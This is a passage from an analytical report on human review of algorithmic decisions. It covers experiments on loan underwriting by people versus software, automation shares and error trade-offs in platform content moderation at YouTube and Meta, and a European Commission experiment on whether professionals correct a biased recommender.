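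The lender's profit was 26.4 per cent of the money it invested in loans that people underwrote, and 2.7 percentage points (10.2 per cent) higher on loans that the software underwrote. The software's borrowers also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points (6.8 per cent), even though it charged them 0.44 percentage points more interest. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft by Jansen and colleagues, found no difference in defaults during the first 12 or 18 months. The gap appeared only by 24 months, so a lender that compared defaults after a year would have concluded that it made no difference whether people or software decided.

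The human underwriters did worst on the loans that a routing rule would typically send to people. Jansen and colleagues trained a model on the lender's older loans and rated a type of loan as more complex the further the model's predictions tended to miss. The software's lead in profit grew with complexity and varied with the borrower's finances. In their online appendix, the researchers divide borrowers into nine groups by credit score and by debt relative to income. The software's profit was 5.31 percentage points higher among borrowers with low scores and high debts, and 2.64 points higher among those with high scores and low debts. It led in all nine groups, by at least 1.77 points, although the abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes people and software as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

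Part of this gap may come from the lender's guidelines, which had underwriters sort borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The software put the same kinds of facts into an equation, so it could price each borrower separately. An underwriter who has to quote one rate for everyone in a tier will undercharge its riskiest borrowers, however well she judges their risk.

Underwriters' pay is another possible cause. A high-risk borrower whose loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate, which made the lender's bid less attractive to the dealer. The human underwriters' loans clustered just below this threshold. Jansen and colleagues report that in this range the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely than the underwriters' to default within three years, and its lead in profit widened to 7.5 points. Indarte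 (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, noted that underwriters earned an average of 41 dollars per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The per-contract pay gave them a reason to keep a risky loan at 125 per cent and bid a low rate.

Indarte also asked whether complex loans were easier to manipulate. If they were, the shortfall on them would be further evidence of bad incentives, but only weak evidence about people's ability to judge risk. The researchers regard both bad incentives and limited ability as causes. The distinction matters because a bank can change how it pays underwriters without replacing them.

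The experiment has three limitations. The researchers had no data on the applicants whom the lender rejected, so, as Indarte pointed out, they could not directly check that the two groups of applicants were alike. An application also became a loan only if the lender's bid beat three to ten others, and a cheap bid may win different customers from an expensive one. Finally, many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit. This probably matters little, because the software still led by 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

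A larger limitation for human review is that these underwriters decided alone, without seeing a recommendation. The experiment shows that this lender did better by replacing underwriters with software on a random half of its applications. It did not test what would have happened if the same underwriters had reviewed the software's decisions.

### LendingClub's income checks

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) tried to measure what a person adds after the software has assessed a borrower. Their paper, *Second Opinions*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML and uses LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020. LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors, verified the income of some borrowers and not others. The researchers compared verified and unverified borrowers who had identical credit profiles.

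Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The researchers attribute this difference to human reviewers, and found that it helped predict who would default even after accounting for the algorithm's assessment. A higher rate can itself cause a default by raising the monthly payment, so the researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the reviewers' judgement of risk. They concluded that the extra interest mostly reflected risk that reviewers had recognised and the algorithm had missed. They allow that some of it may reflect excessive caution, for example because reviewers distrusted the algorithm.

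LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* lists random selection as only one of four grounds for a check, whereas the conclusion depends on the company having chosen borrowers for verification at random. The other grounds are information in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual details, and suspected fraud. LendingClub had checked income or its source on 69.6 per cent of the loans issued since 2008, far more than a small random sample would require.

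Matching borrowers on their credit profiles reduces this problem but may not remove it. LendingClub says its models use hundreds of data points. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, debts and stated income, but that income is unusually high for one applicant's job. The software may therefore require documents from her. If people with such applications default more often, verified borrowers will look riskier than their matches even if the employee who reads the documents adds nothing.

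It is also unclear whether employees changed interest rates at all. LendingClub's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2013, explains that an algorithm gave each standard loan one of 35 grades, which set the interest rate. Models also determined which verification procedures to apply before passing applications to underwriters. According to LendingClub, verification means examining payslips and tax forms or checking income electronically through another company, which may not involve an employee's judgement. If the result is unsatisfactory, LendingClub may refuse the loan or ask for more information. Neither LendingClub's description of verification nor the *Form 10-K* mentions an employee adjusting a borrower's rate, although a payslip showing a lower income might have led the algorithm to recalculate it. LendingClub may have worked differently in later years.

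The data on defaults also exclude the loans that verification stopped, which are probably the cases in which checking documents was most useful. An applicant who invented her salary and was refused, for example, never had a loan to default on. Given these limitations, the study is fairly good evidence that the borrowers LendingClub checked were riskier than they looked on paper, but much weaker evidence that human judgement improved on the algorithm's.

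### Which cases are worth sending

The two studies can both be right, because the people in them had different tasks. The car lender's underwriters made the whole decision, worked from coarse guidelines and earned money for each contract they won. LendingClub's staff, if they influenced the outcome, did so after an algorithm had assessed the borrower, and they could ask for documents the algorithm had not seen. Woo and colleagues believe that reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm, but a simpler explanation would be that reviewers had new information, such as a payslip.

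The borrowers differed too. In 2013, LendingClub's standard loans required a credit score of at least 660, whereas the car lender lent to people many banks would refuse. The studies also measured success differently. Jansen and colleagues measured profit and defaults, which show whether the decisions were good. Woo and colleagues tested whether an adjustment predicted default, which doesn't show whether the loan was priced well, because a reviewer can recognise a risky borrower and still charge her too much.

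A case can be hard because the facts in the file do not settle it, or because a decisive fact is missing. A rule that sends cases to a person based only on the software's uncertainty does not distinguish between the two. The car-loan experiment suggests that a person who sees the same file as the software will not do better just because the software is uncertain. The parents on leave needed someone who could find out when they would return to work.

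Even a competent reviewer can make results worse if she is sent the wrong cases. A reviewer might correct 60 per cent of the software's errors but also reverse 20 per cent of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong in 400 of 1,000 cases, she fixes 240 errors and introduces 120, for a net gain of 120 correct decisions. If it is wrong in only 200 of 1,000, she fixes 120 errors and introduces 160, a net loss of 40. Managers therefore need to know both the reviewer's and the software's error rates for each kind of case.

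The value of human review can also change over time. Khoei compared car loans on either side of the credit-score thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen, where similar borrowers had different chances of getting an automated decision. She found no significant difference in defaults before the pandemic. Afterwards, loans approved automatically became 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years, relative to loans that analysts approved.

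That figure is hard to take at face value, because only 2.7 per cent of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. It is an estimate for the small group of borrowers whose routing depended on the threshold, and its direction is more credible than its size. A broader comparison found a smaller effect, with three-year defaults at fully automated lenders rising by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that also used analysts.

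Khoei thinks analysts realised that government support had inflated credit scores and that workers in some industries were about to lose their jobs. She did not observe their reasoning, but the loans they approved became smaller and shorter than the automated ones. The gap narrowed later, which she attributes to lenders updating their models. Her results give lenders a reason to keep some analysts even when software performs better in ordinary years, since lenders could not hire and train enough of them once the pandemic began.

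### How much platforms decide without a person

Platforms rely on software for a larger share of their decisions than most of these lenders do. TikTok automates 93.8 per cent of its decisions in the EU and 87 per cent of its decisions about videos worldwide. The two figures are not directly comparable because the EU figure also covers comments and advertisements.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because "automated" can refer to how a platform found a post or to how it decided what to do with it. Software may flag a video that a moderator then watches and removes, and only a platform that counts detection will call this automated. For each restriction in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, the platform must state separately whether it used automated means to detect the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. But platforms classify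 their own decisions, and "partially" can cover both a moderator who studied the post and one who accepted a recommendation in two seconds.

Matching banks complicate the count further. Suppose a moderator judges a meme to be hate speech, removes it and adds its fingerprint to the bank, and the software then removes 9,999 copies. The platform can truthfully report that 99.99 per cent of the 10,000 removals were automated, although a person made the only judgement involved. Another platform might have moderators confirm each removal that its software proposes without reading the posts, and it could report no fully automated decisions. The share of decisions reported as automated is therefore weak evidence of how good a platform's oversight is.

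All these percentages also leave out most of what the software does, because the database records only decisions to restrict content or accounts. If a classifier gives a threatening post a score of 0.19 and the platform leaves it up, the database doesn't record that decision. Meta removes less than 1 per cent of what users post on Facebook and Instagram, so the automatic "yes" is by far the largest of the three bands there, and these statistics cover only the other two.

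### YouTube in 2020

Normally, YouTube's software flagged potentially harmful videos and people made most of the final decisions. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. In an August 2020 blog post on enforcement during COVID-19, YouTube explained that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted less accurate decisions, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

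YouTube's transparency reports show that it removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and about 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from roughly 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000. Users appealed slightly under 3 per cent of removals in both periods, but the share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from about 25 per cent to about 50 per cent.

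The stable appeal rate suggests that users had not become more inclined to complain, but the removals they appealed were twice as likely to be wrong by YouTube's own judgement. People mostly appeal when they think they have a case, so these figures don't show that half of all 11.4 million removals were mistakes. They also don't show how much harmful material YouTube would have left up if it had waited for reviewers. The company brought back more human review that September, when its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the software had been less precise than people.

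The episode also shows that a detection figure is a poor measure of human review. Software was the first to flag more than nine in ten of the removed videos both before and after YouTube took many of its reviewers out of the process, so someone who followed only that percentage would hardly have noticed the change.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction on 7 January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten might have been removed wrongly. Meta would continue to search automatically for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would act only after somebody reported a post. It would also require much higher confidence before its software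 removed anything, and would use large language models as a second check on some posts.

If a platform raises its upper cut-off for automatic removal from a confidence score of 0.95 to 0.98, it must either send a post that scores 0.96 to a moderator or leave it up. For minor violations, Meta largely chose to leave posts up. Under its new rule, it acted on user reports instead of scores, so many posts that software would previously have removed stayed up unless someone complained.

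Wired calculated in May 2025 that Meta had removed about 1.6 billion items worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, a third fewer than in the quarter before. In its integrity report for the same period, Meta claimed that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. It also reported that harmful material on Facebook had increased slightly. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of content views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a surge in such posts in March, and the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes.

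A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement does not improve, so the halving alone does not show that Meta became more accurate. The share of removals that were correct is a better measure. Kaplan's estimate implied that 80 to 90 per cent were correct in December 2024. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, around 90 per cent on both Facebook and Instagram, suggest some improvement, but the starting point was a rough estimate and all the numbers come from Meta.

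Relying on reports also affects which harms the platform notices. The target of an insult may report it, but members of a private group who enjoy sharing such insults have little reason to.

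## When reviewers follow the system's recommendation

A reviewer can judge a case herself or defer to the system's recommendation, and the record of her decision seldom shows which she did. Experimenters can find out by choosing the recommendations themselves and making some of them bad. If people follow the bad recommendations as readily as the good ones, they are not checking them.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people would stop a discriminatory system from producing discriminatory decisions, as Article 14 of the AI Act expects. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), involved 1,411 banking and human-resources (HR) professionals in Italy and Germany.

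### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in February 2023 and had them complete two tasks. In the first, which stood in for doing a job, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. They got 61 right on average. In the second, which stood in for repaying a lender, they decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. They could repay any amount, including nothing, and on average they chose to repay 108 points.

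The researchers then trained models on these results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried a subtler correction, giving some training examples more weight than others, but it failed to protect both characteristics at once. Leaving a characteristic out doesn't remove all of its influence, because income, for example, may differ between men and women. Still, the two versions clearly differed, with the generic one grading men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians.

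In the summer of 2023, 705 banking and 706 HR professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 decided without advice, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant. Those with advice also saw a grade beside each fact, from double minus to double plus, and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told people with the generic system that it included gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also asked a question to check that people had understood.

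The choices involved real money. A banker received whatever one of her chosen applicants repaid, and an HR manager earned more if his applicant had solved more sums. Before they began, all the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred, so the researchers could compare these preferences with their choices.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

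The Centre's own accounts of the result appear to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the Centre, states that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". A second article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that they were just as likely to follow a system programmed for fairness as one that was not. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference talk abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they followed the system in 55 per cent of cases.

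The full results show that people chose the applicant with the better overall grade about 55 per cent of the time only when the two applicants' grades were two steps apart, which made the recommendation strongest. Choosing at random would have matched the system's recommendation half the time. The extra five points were not all due to the advice, because professionals who decided without the system also preferred applicants with higher incomes and better interviews, who often earned better grades. After allowing for such characteristics, the researchers found that the grades still had some influence.

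It is therefore fair to describe the advice as "largely ignored" and to use "just as likely" to compare the two systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the experiment, confirms the first point with performance figures that compare the applicants people chose with those the system recommended.

| Advice | Points repaid to bankers per 100 lent | Points repaid had they followed the advice | Sums solved by HR staff's choices | Sums solved had they followed the advice |
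|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic system | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Bankers with the generic system earned 0.7 points more than bankers without advice, although following every recommendation would have earned them 10.7 points more. Bankers with the fair system earned slightly less than those without advice. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Professionals who decided alone did no better than picking applicants at random, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement over the system's.

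The table probably exaggerates what they lost. The models graded the same 528 people they were trained on, and there was no separate test group. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the models look more reliable than they are. The models might have given much less useful advice about new applicants.

### Why following good and bad advice equally is a failure

People ignored much of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but their disagreement helped only if they mainly rejected recommendations that were wrong.

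Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. A reviewer follows 55 per cent of them, regardless of whether they are right. She corrects 45 of the 100 errors but also reverses 405 of the 900 correct recommendations. This leaves 540 correct decisions, compared with 900 if nobody had reviewed them. Only one in ten of her overrides improves a decision. If she followed 80 per cent of the recommendations instead, she would make fewer decisions worse, but still only one in ten of her overrides would be an improvement.

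A second reviewer follows 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. She makes 905 correct decisions, slightly more than the system alone, although she accepts far more of its advice than the first reviewer does. The important measure is the difference between her two rates. If they are equal, her review provides no information about which recommendations are wrong, even though she may appear independent.

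The Joint Research Centre's experiment compared two systems rather than right and wrong recommendations from one system, so the example doesn't apply exactly. Much of the generic system's advice was unobjectionable, such as when two applicants of the same gender and nationality differed only in income. The generic system was also a better guide to making money than the fair one. A banker who cared only about her payment therefore had a reason to follow it more closely, while one who wanted to avoid discrimination had a reason to follow it less. These motives could have offset each other across the group.

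The professionals who had the generic system rated it as fair and as accurate as others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them, partly in capital letters, that it used gender and nationality. This suggests a simpler explanation, that most of them did not see the warning as a reason to judge the advice differently. A bank that tells its analysts about a known bias in its scoring should not assume that they will correct for it.

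The system's bias could still do harm when reviewers ignored most of its advice. A reviewer's haphazard disagreements go in every direction and largely cancel out over many applicants, but a system that consistently grades men higher pushes all its users the same way. Even a small influence on each decision can therefore change who gets loans overall.

### The effects on women and Italians

Without advice, the professionals slightly favoured women. A woman had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise evenly matched man. This preference disappeared among people who used the fair system, which gave no grade for gender. Among people who used the generic system, choices shifted towards men.

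In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues describe this shift as a change from discrimination against men to discrimination against women. In one passage of the longer report, they describe it only as reduced discrimination against men and call the influence of the gender grades marginal. The reversal was clearest among male professionals. So there is good evidence that the generic system made choices less favourable to women, but weaker evidence that it left women worse off than men across the whole group.

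Sixty per cent of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to prefer their compatriots. The generic system reduced Italian applicants' chances. The fair system made no difference, and German professionals who used it still favoured Germans. The longer report is inconsistent about whether the generic system influenced Germans or Italians more, so that detail is best set aside.

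Professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about as strong with either system as with none. The researchers wanted to test a concern, taken from the economist T. A. Khan, that even an unbiased system could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager who will hire a man unless the woman is much better may sometimes hire a woman because he has overestimated her lead. If software gives him exact scores for each applicant, he will reject every woman whose lead is small. The experiment found no sign of this effect.

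The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They did give up money by ignoring the advice, which fits aversion, though there is doubt about how good the models were. But the paper goes too far in ruling out automation bias, because people can ignore most of a system's advice and still absorb some of its bias. The professionals' choices moved in the direction of the generic system's bias after a clear warning.

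### Lenders and recruiters

The results for gender and nationality combine bankers with HR staff. Without advice, the bankers did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income. The preference for women that disappeared with advice must therefore have come mainly from the HR staff. The researchers do not report separately how far the generic system moved bankers against women or Italians, so it would be wrong to cite the experiment as a measurement of discrimination in lending. The repayment figures cover only bankers and support the conclusion that they made little use of the advice.

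Bankers also said they relied on the system less than HR staff did. On a four-point scale, where higher meant more reliance, bankers averaged 2.6 in Germany and 2.5 in Italy, while HR staff averaged 2.9 and 2.8. But Gaudeul and colleagues found that people who reported relying on the system were no more likely to follow it than people who did not. A bank could therefore learn little about whether its analysts defer to the rating by asking how much they depend on it.

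The experiment also differed from real lending in ways that limit what it can show about banks. A risk analyst has the bank's full records, but the bankers saw only six facts about a stranger and had to guess how generous she would be in a game. Their professional experience can't have helped much. They also had to choose one of two applicants each time, whereas a bank can refuse both or lend to both.

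### Why company interests came first

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven later joined group discussions. The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, those of their organisation and those of society. They saw it as their job to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

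Most of the reviewers were positive about using AI at work, but their willingness to rely on it was high for analysing data, lower for guiding decisions and lowest for judging soft information, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. They believed they could judge individual cases better than software. They also complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

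These attitudes suggest that people might defer more at a real bank than they did in the experiment. In the experiment, no manager backed the system, and nobody had to explain why they had ignored it. A bank's rating applies the bank's own lending policy, so an employee who puts the employer first has a reason to follow it even if she doubts its fairness.

The interviews are weak evidence for this. Thirteen volunteers cannot explain the choices of 1,411 people, and the longer report describes the volunteers inconsistently, with four working in banking according to one table and nine according to another. People who volunteer to discuss AI with researchers may also think about it more than their colleagues do.

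### Large errors and small ones

Reviewers might still be useful if they let minor errors pass but stopped the serious ones. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich in 2021, and summarised the experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of people and predicted how well each had done in a mathematics test. They could ask for an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers matched the two sets of estimates almost exactly, and told the students that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

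Of the students who delegated, 66 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust the estimate. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points and made the students more confident in their predictions, but did not improve the predictions. Their adjustments reduced accuracy on average, and they were less likely to adjust an estimate from the model than a nearly identical one from a person.

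The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to change them by less. For example, if the model placed someone at the 50th percentile, a student was less likely to adjust the estimate when the true figure was the 90th percentile than when it was the 55th.

Sele and Chugunova do not explain this pattern in their summary, but one likely reason is that the students and the model had much the same information. Both will underestimate a mathematically talented person whose profile gives no hint of that talent. To correct a large error, a reviewer often needs a fact the software did not have, such as the severance payment in the German example. The students had no such facts and no experience with the task. Analysts who can ask for documents might do better.

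Two older experiments came to similar conclusions about loans. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green, the critic of oversight rules, and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay, with or without a computer's risk estimate. Some ways of presenting the estimate improved the predictions, but participants could not judge how accurate the estimate was, or rely on it more when it was better, with any of the presentations.

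In a second paper, from 2021, Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public play the part of officials, some of whom decided on government loans. Seeing a risk estimate led these loan participants to grant 8.3 per cent less aid, because they gave more weight to risk relative to the loan's purpose of helping people. A recommendation can therefore influence a reviewer's decision even if it makes her prediction more accurate. Neither experiment involved professional lenders, and both are several years old, but the Joint Research Centre's later work with professionals gives little reason to think that expertise solves the problem.

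### Labels and flags in moderation

There is much less experimental evidence for content moderation, and few researchers have access to working moderators. Agostina Calabrese and her colleagues recruited professional moderators for a 2024 paper on hate speech, but they studied how explanations affected the moderators' speed. The paper does not establish how often moderators follow an incorrect label.

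The closest recent test of how people respond to a wrong label used members of the public. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked people to judge political headlines and showed some of them fact-checks written by a language model. The model correctly labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did improve participants' judgement. People believed a true headline less when the model labelled it false, and believed a false headline more when its fact-check was inconclusive.

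If moderators react in the same way, a mistaken "false" label would make them more likely to remove the corrected public-health headline described in the first section. But moderators have training and written rules, and they usually judge whether a post breaks a rule rather than whether it is true. Some also learn from experience which of the software's labels to distrust. These differences could make them rely on the label more or less, and the headline experiment cannot show which.

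Field evidence comes from Wikipedia, which isn't social media. Its moderators are mostly volunteers who choose what to examine, and anyone can see and undo what they do. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker studied them in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021). Wikipedia's software estimates how likely each new edit is to damage an article, and a tool for monitoring recent changes highlights edits that score above certain cut-offs. Edits just above a cut-off are almost the same as those just below it, so if moderators reverse the highlighted ones more often, the flag is probably the reason.

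Moderators reversed flagged edits more often than unflagged edits of nearly equal quality, especially when the edits came from established editors, whose work moderators would otherwise tend to trust. Taken alone, this suggests deference, but flags also draw moderators' attention to edits. An experienced editor's bad edit may survive because nobody opens it, and a moderator who opens it because of the flag can still judge it independently.

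TeBlunthuis and his co-authors also found that other people were less likely to undo a reversal if the edit had been flagged. This suggests that the flags mostly drew attention to edits that deserved to be reversed, although they may also have discouraged others from questioning the decision. The researchers think the flags made moderation fairer, because moderators without them tend to concentrate on newcomers and people without accounts. A paid moderator who receives posts from a queue doesn't choose which ones to review, so a flag may affect her differently.

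### The father's photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked him to send photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account, where the company's software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022 and identified the father only as Mark.

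The pictures were new, so a classifier flagged them rather than a match with a bank of known images. Under Google's procedure, a moderator would then have checked that they met the legal definition of abuse material. Google closed Mark's account and reported him, which led to a police investigation. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Mark lost years of emails and photographs, and his phone number.

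Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs, which suggests that somebody examined them rather than simply confirming what the software had proposed. The company also cited a video it later found in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. A moderator who had never seen the classifier's label might have made the same decision about the photographs, because the nurse's message explaining them was presumably not in the file.

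The case therefore shows that human review did not protect an innocent man, but not that the reviewer deferred to the system. The remedy depends on why the review failed. If she deferred, Google could have hidden the label until she gave her own opinion. If she lacked the context, hiding the label would have changed nothing, and Google would have needed to ask Mark about the pictures before acting.

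### The speech in Pakistan's parliament

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a politician speaking in parliament. He compared the country's crisis to a flood that only sacrifices could stop, and called for public officials to be hanged. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he asked for 50 each of generals, politicians, judges and bureaucrats. He counted himself among those responsible. People shared the post about 20,000 times.

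The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, explains in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) that Meta's automated systems flagged the video as a possible violation 45 times between June and September 2023. Each flag created a report for review, but ordinary moderators reviewed only two. One moderator found no violation, and the other decided that the post broke Meta's rule against violence and incitement.

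The post might have come down at that point, but the news outlet was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from selected accounts an extra review before removal. Meta's specialists then decided that the video did not break the rules, and in April 2024 the Board agreed. It considered the call for hangings political exaggeration and noted that the outlet was reporting the speech rather than endorsing it. When the video appeared, Meta's exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat was in its internal guidance for reviewers but not in its public rules.

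Meta's systems assessed the same video repeatedly, so the 45 flags are weaker evidence against the post than 45 independent opinions would be. The 43 reports that ordinary moderators did not review are not evidence either way about deference, because nobody at that level had a chance to defer.

The first moderator disagreed with the flag, so he didn't defer to it. The second may have deferred, or he may have read "hanged" literally and applied the rule as he understood it. Their disagreement shows that a flag did not always determine the outcome, and that much could depend on which moderator received the post. A user outside cross-check would not have had the extra review that kept the post online.

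### What one case can show

A single case can show that a wrong decision passed human review, and sometimes at what point. It can also disprove a general claim, such as that Meta's moderators always do what the software proposes, but it can't show how often reviewers defer to the system. Mark's case became public because it ended badly, and Meta referred the Pakistani speech to the Board because the decision was hard. Neither was chosen to represent the moderators' ordinary work, in which they may follow thousands of correct flags without anyone hearing about it.

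A single case usually can't show that a particular reviewer deferred to the system, because that depends on what she would have decided without the recommendation. Researchers can estimate this for a group by giving the same posts to similar moderators with and without the system's label, but they can't determine it for an individual moderator who has already seen the label.

Even with a large collection of cases, it is hard to establish that a system improperly influenced its reviewers if people disagree about what an unbiased decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this difficulty for hiring. A person who oversees a hiring system has to protect candidates' rights under EU anti-discrimination law, which courts have applied largely by looking at context. Meeting the developer's statistical measure of fairness isn't enough. The two moderators showed that the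 same difficulty arises with posts that call for hangings as a figure of speech.

Written reasons would help, but Meta's moderators don't have to give them. In an earlier case about news reporting on the Taliban, Meta could not tell the Oversight Board why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, because moderators only had to classify the violation. The Board took the matching mistakes as a sign that Meta's rules on praising and reporting on such groups were poorly understood. Both reviewers might instead have trusted the same flag, and without a record of their reasoning, neither explanation could be ruled out.

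## When loan officers overrule the system

In most of the experiments on following recommendations, reviewers had much the same information as the software. A loan officer can often learn more, for example by phoning the applicant to ask why his income fell. Her override improves the decision when she has learned something relevant that isn't in the system, or has noticed an error in how the system used its data. But if she overrides a sound recommendation, perhaps for a reason unrelated to whether the borrower will repay, she makes the decision worse.

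### What officers do well and badly

Hard information, unlike soft information, consists of facts that fit a bank's data fields, such as turnover or existing debts. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, measured how well loan officers used each kind. He studied more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no scoring algorithm, so its officers had no recommendation to override. Because it assigned applications at random, the 28 officers in the sample dealt with similar borrowers. Interest was fixed at 24 to 25 per cent a year and managers usually set the term, so an officer's main decision was how much to lend. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan, or 8,000 dollars.

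Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment from hard information alone. On the remaining loans, he calculated what the lender would have earned by giving larger amounts to the borrowers the model considered safer. Profit rose by at least 38 per cent in this simulation. In the model, 147 facts helped to predict repayment, whereas each officer's decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also tended to weigh each fact separately, so they missed how facts affect one another. For instance, a large debt may ruin a shrinking shop but not a growing one.

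To isolate soft information, Liu built another model for each officer, which predicted her decisions from the hard information in the file. If this model expects her to lend a shopkeeper 50,000 yuan and she lends 70,000, something outside the file must explain the other 20,000, such as what she heard on the phone. Liu found that these differences strongly predicted how the loans turned out, which they would not have done if they were just whims.

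Officers also overreacted to striking figures. They lent too little, by the model's standard, to borrowers with a very bad number somewhere in their accounts, such as a collapse in cash flow. Such a number is a real warning, since 28.1 per cent of borrowers who defaulted had one, compared with 15.8 per cent of those who did not. But it also led officers to gather more soft information. Liu reasons that a phone call is most useful when a strange figure could mean either serious trouble or a one-off event. Officers may therefore be better at noticing which figures need explaining than at judging how much they should count.

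### Lenders with a slider

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders who already receive a recommendation get more freedom to depart from it. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they delivered goods and let business customers pay later. All used Credit2B, a platform that pools suppliers' payment records. Its machine-learning model estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The platform converted that estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe.

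On 30 November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended credit line, and they could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Credit2B told them by email and in an online seminar to use it for private information that the model lacked. For example, a supplier who knew that a customer had just won a big contract could raise a recommended 50,000 dollars to 65,000. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

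The slider also removed a bureaucratic obstacle. Many suppliers required a Credit2B report before they approved credit, and some allowed little or no departure from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so the new amount met this requirement. After the slider was introduced, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, without lending more in total.

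Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Costello and colleagues counted a default when a debt that was on schedule one month was up to 30 days late the next, which is much milder than a failure to repay. But fewer debts also went to collection agencies, and customers' average score at an outside credit bureau, Experian, improved by 2 to 3 points more.

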